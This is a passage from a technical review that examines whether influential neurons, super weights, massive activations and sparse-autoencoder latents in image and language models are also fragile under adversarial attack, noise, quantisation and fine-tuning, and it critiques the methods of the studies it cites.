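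Which neurons count as fragile also depends on the attack. In the early layers, attacks aimed at different classes changed mostly the same neurons, but in the late layers they changed different ones. A late neuron may therefore be unstable under an attack meant to make the network label an image a frog, but stable when the target label is a truck.

Relative change also grew with depth. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to eight brightness steps out of 255, the change averaged 1.18 times normal activity in VGG-16's tenth convolutional layer and 1.88 times in its thirteenth. Under random noise, relative change peaked at the third layer, dropped sharply and then rose gradually. These differences between layers don't affect the correlations above, which come from a single layer.

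### Evening out influence during training

A year later, Suri and Evans changed how a network distributes influence and tested whether attacks became less effective. Their "sensitivity" score measures influence, so their work can't show directly whether influential neurons are fragile.

They added two penalties to the training of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. The first discourages large differences between a neuron's outgoing weights to the correct class and to the other classes. The second discourages any one neuron from supplying a large share of the difference between two class scores. Together, the penalties push the network to rely on many neurons for its decisions. The attacks in the table could change each pixel by up to eight brightness steps.

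| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Success of standard attack | Success of 16 single-neuron attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| On attacked pictures | 78.3% | 50.7% | 47.9% |
| With influence evened out | 92.9% | 49.5% | 66.9% |

Against the standard attack, evening out influence seems to halve the attacker's success while barely lowering accuracy, whereas training on attacked pictures lowers accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points. But the single-neuron attack in the last column shows that the standard attack missed many pictures on which the evened-out network was vulnerable. A single-neuron attack searches for a small change to the picture that reproduces the output the network would give if one chosen neuron had moved far enough to flip the answer. Trying 16 neurons in turn and counting any success fooled the evened-out network 66.9% of the time.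 Suri and Evans also found that attacks designed against an ordinary network often worked on the evened-out one. These results suggest that the training made successful attacks harder to find as well as less common.

In the networks trained on attacked pictures, single-neuron attacks succeeded more often when they targeted a more influential neuron, at least for the first 400 or so of the 512 neurons. This doesn't show that influential neurons are easier to change. An influential neuron needs to change less to flip the answer, so attacks on it would succeed more often even if all neurons were equally easy to change. The attack also aims at the network's output rather than the neuron's activity, so it can succeed by changing other neurons.

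These two studies suggest that training can change influence and fragility separately. Zhang and colleagues found that training VGG-16 on attacked pictures made neurons throughout the network change less under attack. Suri and Evans found that similar training left the distribution of influence in VGG-19 largely unchanged, with most neurons moderately influential and a few highly influential. The penalties, by contrast, reduced the largest outgoing effects.

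### The most changeable neurons in 21 language models

Both of those studies used image classifiers that are small by current standards. Qin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) made a much larger set of measurements on transformers, using 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

They turned a 30-token passage from Wikipedia into embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and added random noise to every number. The noise had a standard deviation of 5. They repeated this 100 times and scored each neuron by its average absolute change:

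$$\text{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \left| a_s - \tilde{a}_{i,s} \right|$$

where $a_s$ is the neuron's activity on the clean passage and $\tilde{a}_{i,s}$ its activity in the $i$-th noisy run. They then switched neurons off in that order until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

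Ten of the 21 models reached this point after only three or four neurons. Qwen2.5-72B needed three out of more than 1.1 billion, by the study's count, and its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles rose from 10.2 to about 22,400. It also scored zero on all seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. At the other extreme, Qwen2.5-32B needed 45 neurons, and its perplexity rose only from 7.4 to 101. In their abstract, Qin and colleagues attribute a perplexity increase of "up to 20 orders of magnitude" to Qwen2.5-72B, but that figure belongs to Gemma-7B. Qwen2.5-72B's perplexity rose by a little over three orders of magnitude.

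The search follows the fragility ranking strictly, so the three neurons that brought down Qwen2.5-72B were the three that changed most under noise. Influence and fragility could still be almost uncorrelated across the whole model. Suppose that in a model with $n$ neurons, the three most influential are also the three most fragile, in the same order, and the two rankings are otherwise unrelated. Each of the three adds about $3/n$ to the rank correlation, so the correlation would be about 0.009 with 1,000 neurons and about 0.000009 with a million. Qin and colleagues don't report a correlation. Their appendix lists a link between sensitivity and criticality as an assumption that makes the search computationally feasible, so the search's success shouldn't be treated as a measurement of that link.

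The neurons are critical mainly as a group. In Llama-3.2-1B, the search found four, and Qin and colleagues switched off every combination of them. Switching off any one raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, any three raised it to between 22.7 and 24.9, and all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Influence is usually measured by switching off one unit at a time, and by that measure each of these neurons has little. Each still raised perplexity more than ten randomly chosen neurons from an earlier step in the same kind of layer, which raised it by only 0.002 on average. In Llama-3.2-3B, switching off one of the four critical neurons alone slightly lowered perplexity.

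The noise was also strong enough to drown out the passage, since it had size 5 and the numbers in a token's embedding are typically well below 1 in the Llama and Qwen models. The score therefore compares a neuron's activity on real text with its activity on something close to nonsense. When Qin and colleagues tried weaker noise on Llama-3.3-70B, the number of neurons they had to switch off fluctuated until the noise reached 5, where it settled at seven. A neuron that changes a lot under such noise might not change much when somebody misspells a word or rephrases a question.

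Some evidence suggests that these neurons stay influential across ordinary inputs. Qin and colleagues repeated the search on a 70-billion-parameter model with 16 passages on various subjects, in five languages, and found the same three neurons each time. By that standard, the neurons have a consistent role on normal text, even though they are fragile under heavy noise.

### Comparisons with other rankings

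If fragility is a good guide to influence, ranking neurons by fragility should find critical neurons sooner than other rankings do. Qin and colleagues tested this on three models of about 70 billion parameters. They switched off up to 1,000 neurons chosen at random, by the size of their activity, or by the size of their gradient (how fast perplexity changes with the neuron's activity). None of these methods did nearly as much damage as switching off the three to seven neurons ranked most fragile. Ranking by activity did moderately well, while the damage from ranking by gradient levelled off quickly.

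The gradient ranking is a weak baseline because it measures only a neuron's outgoing effect and ignores its activity. A neuron with very high activity and a small gradient could rank low but still have a large effect when switched off. Multiplying the gradient by the activity would give a fairer comparison.

The appendix allows a more telling comparison. In three smaller models, Qin and colleagues switched off the attention neurons that changed most under noise and, separately, the same number of randomly chosen ones. They reported the results in separate tables to show that attention layers contain no neurons whose removal is catastrophic. Comparing the two sets of results shows whether, among units of the same kind, those that change more are also more influential. Each pair below gives perplexity after removing the most changeable neurons, then the average after removing random ones.

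| Model | Nothing removed | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18.16 | 18.16 / 18.19 | 24.05 / 18.43 | 109.27 / 28.32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.92 | 17.90 / 18.01 | 19.17 / 18.54 | 24.37 / 28.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.47 | 13.47 / 13.47 | 13.82 / 13.54 | 14.83 / 14.10 |

The ten most changeable attention neurons did no more damage than ten random ones in any of the three models. The top 100 did more damage than a random 100 in all three, and the difference was clear in the Qwen model and the larger Llama. The top 1,000 did more damage than a random 1,000 in two models and slightly less in the third, although the random results varied a lot in the two smaller models. Changeable neurons seem to matter more, but the tendency is weak and uneven, and it does not hold for the top ten.

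Outside attention, removing the ten neurons that change most appears to do much more damage than removing random ones. One table gives perplexities of 40.3, 73.6 and 16.5 for the same three models after the ten most changeable neurons were removed from two other steps of the feed-forward layers (the layers that contain the ordinary neurons). Removing ten random neurons from one of those steps left perplexity almost unchanged. The paper contradicts itself about the other step, because another table lists exactly the same figures as the results of removing random neurons from it. The figures probably belong to the ranked neurons, since the random results elsewhere all come with a measure of spread and these don't.

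### Is scale the explanation?

Measuring absolute change favours neurons with large activity, which could greatly affect a ranking of the whole model. Most of the critical neurons are outputs of the last step in a feed-forward layer. Qin and colleagues mention earlier work that found very large activations at fixed positions across transformer layers.

They argue that their neurons are not "scale outliers". Their main evidence is that the collapse is the same whether the computer stores numbers with 16, 32 or 64 bits. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, perplexity rises from 17.92 to 1.59 million at all three precisions. This rules out rounding errors as the cause. But a neuron can have activity a thousand times larger than its neighbours' at any precision, so the test doesn't show whether large activity put these neurons at the top of the ranking.

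Two further checks are hard to interpret. Qin and colleagues report that the values of RMSNorm, a step that divides a layer's activations by their overall size, changed by exactly zero after they removed the critical neurons. That would be surprising if they measured the size of the activations, since the removed activity feeds into later layers, and inevitable if they measured the step's learned weights, which removing neurons can't change. They also removed the normalisation from one layer at a time in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and found that removing the critical neurons still gave a perplexity of at least 67,000. They don't report the perplexity with the normalisation removed and the neurons left in place, so we can't tell how much of that damage the neurons caused.

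The comparison with the activity ranking is better evidence. The two rankings didn't reach the same neurons at about the same point, as they should have if absolute change only reflected large activity. The strength of this evidence depends on how the activity ranking combined values from different tokens, because a neuron that is very active on one token and quiet on the others could rank near the top or far down.

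Another of their experiments suggests that scale does matter. They multiplied the activity of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B by various factors. Halving the activity raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, but multiplying it by 0.3 raised perplexity to about 2,200, and switching the neurons off raised it to 3.9 million. Reversing the sign of the activity raised perplexity only to 26. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed the same pattern, with a perplexity of about 22,000 when they switched its critical neurons off and 126 when they reversed the sign.

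Reversing a neuron's sign moves it twice as far from its normal value as switching it off does. If these neurons mattered because of the information in their exact values, reversal should do at least as much damage. It did far less, so the model seems to depend mainly on their activity being large, whether positive or negative. Normalisation could explain this, because the model divides activations by their overall size, and one very large value therefore keeps the others small. Reversing that value's sign leaves the overall size unchanged, whereas removing it makes all the others larger. Qin and colleagues don't propose this explanation, and it would need a direct test. If it is right, their large activity makes these neurons both influential and prone to large absolute changes.

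Ranking the neurons again by relative change would help to explain why the critical neurons rank near the top. If they stayed there, large activity couldn't be the only reason.

### Selectivity as a third variable

Influence and fragility could also be correlated because both depend on a third property. Selectivity is an obvious candidate, since researchers, including Bocini, often choose selective units to study. A unit that responds to only one kind of picture might have an unusually large effect on the output and also be easy to disturb.

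For the first half of this idea, the best-known test comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They define a unit's class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. One that responds only to dogs scores 1.

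They switched off units one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images increased. In a simple network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the error less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units increased the error no more than removing others.

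The correlation of −0.428 pools units from all layers, which makes it more negative, because selectivity increased with depth in this network while removing units from early layers did more damage. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately, they found that most of the negative relationship came from early layers and that later layers showed none.

Activity may explain why selectivity predicts influence so poorly. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted the units of each layer into a four-by-four grid by their selectivity for a class and their average activity, with the same number of units in each cell. They removed the units in one cell at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. They tested four image networks, using 50 classes for AlexNet and eight for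 the others.

In all four networks, removing the cell whose units were both the most selective and the most active did the most damage. Removing neighbouring cells did far less damage in AlexNet and VGG-16, while in ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2 some of the other cells mattered too. The size of the effect varied greatly with the class. Removing the most damaging cell from one AlexNet layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, but removing any one cell from any layer pushed "junco", a small bird, down by no more than 60.

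Hayne and colleagues did almost no damage when they removed units that were selective *against* a class, meaning quiet for that class and active for other things. This makes sense, because switching off a quiet unit removes very little. A simple classifier could nonetheless use these units' activity to tell whether the class was present. Hayne and colleagues measured selectivity as the difference between a unit's average activity on the class and on other pictures, so unlike Morcos and colleagues' measure, theirs grows with the unit's scale. Being both selective and active by these measures largely means being very active on the class, which also raises a unit's influence under ablation.

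The second half of the idea is that selective units are easier to disturb. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed selectivity directly by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized it. They then tested the networks on ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur, and on adversarial attacks.

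Lowering selectivity made networks more robust to ordinary image corruptions but more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, the best setting raised accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, with improvements for all 15 types of corruption. Conversely, training that improves robustness to corruption reduced selectivity, while training on adversarial images increased it. Selective units may therefore go with either fragility or robustness, depending on the disturbance.

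These results concern the accuracy of whole networks, but Leavitt and Morcos measured how fast each unit's activity changes with the pixels of an image. In low-selectivity networks, unit activity was more sensitive to these changes on average, yet the networks were more robust to corruption. When a network spreads information over many units, errors in some of them may cancel out, so less stable units don't necessarily make a network less reliable.

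Changeability varied more in high-selectivity networks, both between units and across pictures for a single unit. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this inconsistency makes attacks harder because an attacker can't rely on the same units to respond every time. The finding about variation across pictures is more reliable because the measure divides the spread of a unit's changeability by its average, which cancels out the unit's scale. Variation between units could partly reflect their different scales.

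None of this shows that a network's more selective units change more when the input is disturbed. Networks with high selectivity could be harder to attack overall even if their most selective units changed the most.

We can still put a limit on how much selectivity could explain. If influence and fragility are related only through selectivity, and the relationships are linear, then

$$r_{\text{influence, fragility}} = r_{\text{influence, selectivity}} \times r_{\text{selectivity, fragility}}$$

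With Morcos and colleagues' figure of 0.095 for the digit network, selectivity could produce a correlation between influence and fragility of at most 0.095 in either direction, even if it determined fragility completely. If selectivity and fragility had a correlation of 0.5, the pooled figure of −0.428 would give −0.21, so influential units would be slightly steadier. In later layers, where selectivity didn't predict damage, the product is close to zero. Normal activity seems a stronger candidate for a third variable because both scores depend on it directly.

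## Do influential units survive changes to the weights?

Changing a single influential weight can destroy a language model's ability to write. This shows that the model depends on that weight, but not whether influential units drift more than others when all the weights change. The evidence on drift is more limited and mixed. Some of the most influential parts of a model stay in place through fine-tuning, but larger sets of influential neurons gain and lose members during training. Few studies compare these neurons with less influential ones.

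### One weight among billions

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one weight of the language model Llama-7B to zero raised its perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered its average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1%. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights instead raised perplexity only to 6.08 and lowered accuracy to 69.2%.

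This "super weight" connects one neuron in an early layer to one channel of the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer receives and adds to. The neuron's activity is already unusually high, and the weight amplifies it, so the channel holds a huge value through the later layers. Removing the weight reduced that value by 75%. Restoring the value without the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect accuracy in other ways. Yu and colleagues list between one and six super weights in each of nine models.

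Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. In five other models, zeroing the two largest weights had almost no effect, and they concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. But they chose those weights by size, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that most large weights are dispensable. Qin and colleagues also tested one of those five, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and found that switching off 11 neurons raised perplexity from 12.4 to about 400. The model therefore depends heavily on a few units, even though it can do without its two largest weights.

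Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks ("experts"), may depend less on single weights. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) found true super weights in only one of the models tested, Qwen3-MoE. The others kept writing coherent text after Wesel zeroed the candidate weights. Wesel suggests that training these models to share work evenly among experts also spreads influence, but didn't test this. However, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that such models rely heavily on a very small number of experts.

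Other weights may be able to compensate for the loss of a super weight, even in a model that depends on it. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance without recreating the original weight.

### Large values that barely change

Super weights help create huge values called massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found up to four of them at a time in LLaMA2-7B, the largest about 10,000 times the size of a typical value. They occur in two channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The model's super weight feeds into one of these two channels.

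When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations to zero, perplexity became too large to compute and average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. Zeroing the same number of typical values did no harm. Yet the massive activations are nearly constant across texts. The table gives their average and standard deviation over 100 texts.

| Model | Activation | Average | Standard deviation | Relative to average |
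|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Largest | 2,556.8 | 141.0 | 5.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Second largest | −1,507.0 | 83.0 | 5.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Median size | 0.2 | 0.3 | 150% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Largest | −1,277.5 | 14.6 | 1.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Second largest | −787.8 | 8.0 | 1.0% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Median size | −0.3 | 0.6 | 200% |

Massive activations are highly influential, yet they vary unusually little relative to their size. In absolute terms, however, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B varies 470 times as much as a typical value, so it would rank near the top by absolute change.

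The type of ablation matters just as much. Setting the massive activations to their averages left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.9%, so they have almost no influence when measured by mean ablation. This is because they barely vary, so replacing them with their averages changes little. Neither mean ablation nor resample ablation can detect the influence of a perfectly steady unit. A study that uses either method is therefore more likely to find that influential units vary a lot, even if zero ablation would not show the same pattern.

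Units that behave consistently across ordinary texts may still change under a severe disturbance. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single input channel to one feed-forward layer controls whether massive activations appear. They appear when the channel's value is high enough (or low enough, depending on the model), so a disturbance that pushed it across the threshold could remove a massive activation. This might explain why the neurons that Qin and colleagues found critical changed so much under heavy noise but kept the same role on ordinary passages, though nobody seems to have tested the connection.

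### Rounding to fewer bits

Rounding weights to fewer bits, known as quantisation, makes a model smaller and changes nearly all its weights at once. The simplest method divides the range between the smallest and largest weight in a block into equal steps, and moves each weight to the nearest step. Yu and colleagues give the step size for $N$ bits as

$$\Delta = \frac{\max - \min}{2^{N-1} - 1}$$

With three bits and weights between −1 and 1, the step between rounded values is 0.29. If the block also contains a weight of 10, the step becomes 1.57, and every ordinary weight rounds to either −1 or 0.57. The large weight makes rounding worse for the other weights in the block, but it keeps its own exact value because it marks the end of the range.

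Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, however influential the weight is, so there is no direct reason to expect influential weights to change more in absolute terms. Large weights change least relative to their size.

The network may still depend on an influential weight being accurate, so quantisation methods often protect such weights. Yu and colleagues found that, on Llama-7B, AWQ enlarges the super weight 12-fold before rounding, and SqueezeLLM stores the most extreme 0.05% of weights, which always include the super weight, at higher precision. Influential activations may need protecting too. Rounding the weights and activations of OLMo-7B to eight bits raised its perplexity from 7.51 to 8.70, but when Yu and colleagues left one very large activation out of the rounding and then restored it, perplexity rose only to 7.80. Part of this improvement comes from the other activations,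 which can be rounded in smaller steps once the large one is left out. These results measure the performance of whole networks, so they don't show which units changed most.

A unit can be fragile simply because its activations are very large. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that massive activations in Gemma-3 exceeded about 65,500, the largest number a common 16-bit format can store, and became infinite.

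### Curvature is a measure of influence

Researchers often call a weight sensitive if the network's error has high curvature (a large second derivative) with respect to it. This is the stiffness discussed earlier, applied to one weight. Near a trained solution, changing the weight by $\delta$ raises the error by about $\tfrac{1}{2} H \delta^2$, where $H$ is the curvature. The formula doesn't give the likely size of $\delta$.

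In the two-unit network, suppose the correct output is 16 and the error is half the squared difference between the actual and correct outputs. Both units have an activity of 4, and the curvature for each outgoing weight is the activity squared, or 16. Setting A's outgoing weight of 3 to zero raises the error by ½ × 16 × 3² = 72. Zero ablation of A lowers the output by 12, which gives the same error, ½ × 12² = 72. Both calculations give 8 for B, and for each unit the curvature measure is half the squared influence.

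However, curvature could affect drift indirectly. Subramanian and colleagues point out that if a weight multiplies an activity $M$ times larger than usual, its curvature is $M^2$ times larger. A training method that divides the slope of the error by the curvature would then move that weight only $1/M$ as far as a typical one, so influential weights should be especially stable. But they acknowledge that Adam, the standard training method, doesn't divide by curvature and moves weights by roughly equal amounts.

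Their measurements give the prediction little support. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, they compared the curvature of candidate super weights with that of random weights in the same matrices, expecting a ratio of about 100. The median ratio was 0.86, so the typical candidate had slightly less curvature than a random weight. A few extreme cases raised the average to 2.48. They take the high average and the extreme cases as support for the theory, but they hadn't zeroed the candidates to check that these were true super weights.

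### Weakening connections on purpose

In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) multiplied a unit's outgoing weights by a factor $\beta$ below 1, and counted the unit as important for a class if this significantly changed the output for that class. They did this 1,000 times, with $\beta$ ranging from about 0.01, which almost removes the connections, to about 0.5. In four image networks, 98% to 100% of the important units appeared in every run. This stability could easily be mistaken for evidence about drift.

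Only the strength of the intervention varied, while the network's trained weights stayed the same. The result shows that this strength hardly affects which units count as important, but not what would happen to those units if training or noise changed the weights.

For the last layer, we can derive the result without running the experiment. If a unit has activity $a$ and outgoing weight $w$, multiplying the weight by $\beta$ lowers the class score by $(1-\beta)aw$. Going from $\beta = 0$ to $\beta = 0.5$ therefore halves the effect on every picture. The average effect and its standard error both halve, so their ratio, which determines significance, stays the same. The test would select the same units at any strength of weakening, however unstable they were. In earlier layers the effects aren't exactly proportional, so the agreement there tells us something about the method.

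### Which units change in fine-tuning?

Yu and colleagues found that the super weights in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B each stayed at the same positions after instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests. These influential weights therefore survived, but less influential ones may have survived just as well.

Subramanian and colleagues describe super weights as stable under LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to selected matrices. But they applied LoRA to the attention layers, while most super weights are in the feed-forward layers, so those weights couldn't have changed. In another run they applied it to the feed-forward matrices, and the accuracy of OLMo-1B on science questions rose from 60.7% to 68.8%. They could have used that run to check whether super weights change more than other weights, but they report only the accuracy.

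They also trained 4,096 super weights while freezing everything else, and accuracy fell to 26.3%, close to chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64.2%. This result again shows dependence, since the experimenters chose which weights would change.

In the most direct comparison so far, the weights of "keystone" neurons moved about as far in fine-tuning as those of the other neurons. This suggests that the weights of influential neurons are neither more nor less stable than others. *H-Neurons* measures drift by the cosine similarity between a neuron's weights before and after tuning, which rescaling the neuron doesn't affect. This measure would suit further comparisons.

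Several studies measure how neurons change in fine-tuning without measuring their influence:

- *Flash Interpretability* compared every feed-forward neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 in all, with the same neuron in the instruction-tuned version. The token that the neuron most favoured was the same in 75.4% of cases. The influential "dog" neuron was one of those that kept their token.
- *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found only small changes in activation patterns in three families of models.
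- *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) found that the set of neurons responding to a given instruction changed considerably.

These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a neuron close to the cutoff for "responding" can enter or leave the set after a small change in activity.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranks neurons by importance before and after each stage of training. The median correlation between the rankings before and after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, was 0.97 in one model (OLMoE) and 0.85 in another (Instella). For later stages it was above 0.99, so important neurons mostly remained important. But a correlation over all neurons doesn't show whether the most important ones changed rank more or less than the rest, and their activity could have changed while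 their importance stayed the same.

The connections between influential units may be less stable than the units themselves. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked circuits, the sets of units and connections that carry out a task, during fine-tuning on three mathematical tasks. The connections changed two to three times as much as the units. Some of that difference may come from how circuit membership is defined. If a unit belongs to a circuit whenever at least one of its connections does, it can lose most of its connections and still count as unchanged.

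### Turnover during the original training

There is clearer evidence that influential units get replaced during the original training, which changes weights much more than fine-tuning does. Wilam summarises a study that attributed 906 facts to individual neurons at successive checkpoints of OLMo-7B. Between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart, the top 1% of neurons overlapped by at most 10.2%. Two random lists of that length would share about 1%, so there was some continuity, but most of the top neurons were different.

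Another study in Wilam's summary followed the units that make verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M. Accuracy settled by step 2,000, but the attention heads responsible kept changing in every run. The number of neurons involved fell from 555 to a few dozen, and those largely persisted.

Wilam suggests that the size of the set matters. A few dozen neurons with clearly higher scores than the rest can stay on the list through moderate changes. Wilam's own lists contain 7,373 neurons each, and the scores have no natural gap at which to end the list, so many neurons sit close to the cutoff. High turnover in a long list therefore doesn't show that its members are unusually unstable. In any ranking, some neurons also reach the top because their scores were overestimated by chance at that checkpoint, and those scores tend to fall at the next one even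 if the neurons haven't changed.

### Neurons that reappear in other networks

Retraining from a different random start is the largest change to the weights. If the sloppy-model argument is right, the influential parts of a network should reappear after retraining more reliably than the other parts.

There is some evidence that the most influential components recur across models. Yu and colleagues found super weights in nine models from several developers, and these weights always connect a feed-forward neuron to the residual stream, though at different positions. But the search was designed to find this pattern, so it doesn't show whether less influential components recur equally often.

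Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared all the feed-forward neurons in five copies of GPT2-medium, trained from different random starts. A neuron's position means nothing across copies, so they matched neurons by activity on 100 million tokens. For each neuron $i$ in the first copy, they calculated the excess correlation

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

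where $m$ runs over the four other copies. The first term is the neuron's correlation with its best match in copy $m$. The second is its best correlation after they replaced the neurons of each layer with random mixtures of themselves. Subtracting it removes the similarity that any neuron would find among so many candidates.

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or 1.3%, met this threshold, compared with 4.2% in GPT2-small. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, which is only indirect evidence that they are influential, because weight decay shrinks weights that don't reduce the error. They are also usually inactive and occasionally very active, so they could matter a great deal for a few tokens and little on average.

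*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) measured both the influence and stability of neurons in five copies of GPT-2 Small at three checkpoints, using the same cutoff of 0.5. Between 4.7% and 5.7% of neurons were universal, or roughly 1,700 to 2,100 per copy. More than 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint. Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. Taken at face value, these results mean the most influential neurons are also stable.

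However, the ablation result is hard to believe. The other neurons make up about 95% of the total, so GPT-2 Small would have to work almost normally with only one in twenty of its feed-forward neurons. Nandan and colleagues don't explain how it could. It seems more likely that there was a mistake in the ablation, or that the control group was smaller than the text describes.

Nandan and colleagues' stability measure is also not quite the one we need, because it compares a neuron with neurons in other copies at the same checkpoint rather than with its own earlier activity. A neuron that took on a new role would still count as persistent if it had a close match for that role. The remaining neurons have no matches to lose, so the study has no comparable figure for them. It also can't provide a correlation across individual neurons, because neurons were ablated in groups.

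Differences between layers complicate the result further. Universal neurons persisted most often in the last two layers, at rates over 90%, but zeroing them did by far the most damage in the first layer.

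## Does the pattern recur in learned features, and is measured influence itself stable?

For the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the best evidence is against a trade-off between influence and stability. When researchers retrain an SAE, the latents that reappear matter more to the language model than the ones that don't. But that result compares two groups of latents, and it concerns retraining the SAE, not disturbing the model's inputs. Nobody appears to have published a correlation between influence and stability across individual latents. Influence also varies a lot from one input to the next, which a single score doesn't show.

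### The two halves of a latent

An SAE takes the activations $h$ of one layer, calculates an activity $z_i$ for each latent, and then adds up the latents' directions $d_i$ to get an approximation $\hat h$ of the original:

$$z_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The encoder weights $e_i$ determine when latent $i$ is active, and the decoder direction $d_i$ determines what it adds. The constants $b_i$ and $b$ are also learned. As with a neuron, fragility depends on the incoming parameters, while influence also depends on the outgoing ones. Researchers often fix the length of $d_i$ at 1, which prevents the rescaling that makes neurons hard to compare. The activity $z_i$ is then the size of the latent's contribution.

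In the popular TopK design, the SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, such as the top 64, and sets the rest to zero. A latent can therefore drop to zero because other latents became more active, even if its own input hardly changed.

### Latents that miss their own concept

A latent that responds to passages about watermelons should also respond to new passages about watermelons. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this for thousands of latents. For each one, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate the latent and had it write ten new passages like them. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the ten that activate it. High sensitivity here means the latent is stable, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues mean by a sensitive neuron.

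The main test used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well. But among the 1,347 that were easiest to interpret, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those responded to at most a fifth.

To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues showed human judges 62 of the passages that had failed to activate their latent, mixed with real examples and unrelated text. The judges rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the latent's usual passages, compared with 83% of the real examples. So the failures were due to the latents much more often than to the passages.

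These results probably make latents look more stable than they are. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that activated too rarely or that often stopped activating when their example passages were shortened, which left only 2,061 of 10,000. The score also doesn't measure how strongly a latent activates, so one whose activation dropped by 99% would still count as stable.

The study did not measure influence. The closest proxy is how often a latent is active, since a latent that is active more often has more chances to affect the output. This frequency had a correlation of only −0.06 with sensitivity. If someone measured influence by ablating the same 2,061 latents, a near-zero correlation between influence and sensitivity would have a confidence interval of about ±0.04.

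Such a study would have to avoid another kind of coupling, in which the influence score depends on stability. Suppose a latent is active on a share $s$ of the passages about its subject, and removing it changes the output by $e$ whenever it is active. Its average influence over all those passages, active or not, is $s \times e$. With $e = 10$, a latent active on 90% of the passages has an influence of 9, and one active on 30% has an influence of 3. This would make influential latents look steadier and could hide a trade-off between influence and stability. Measuring influence only on passages where the latent is active avoids the problem.

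Average sensitivity also falls as SAEs get larger, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. One known cause of missed passages is feature absorption, in which a "math" latent does not activate whenever a more specific "algebra" latent does, because training rewards the SAE for using few latents. If dividing a concept among more latents also reduces the influence of each, then pooling SAEs of different sizes would create a correlation between influence and sensitivity in the same way as pooling layers.

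### Latents that match a feature but never respond

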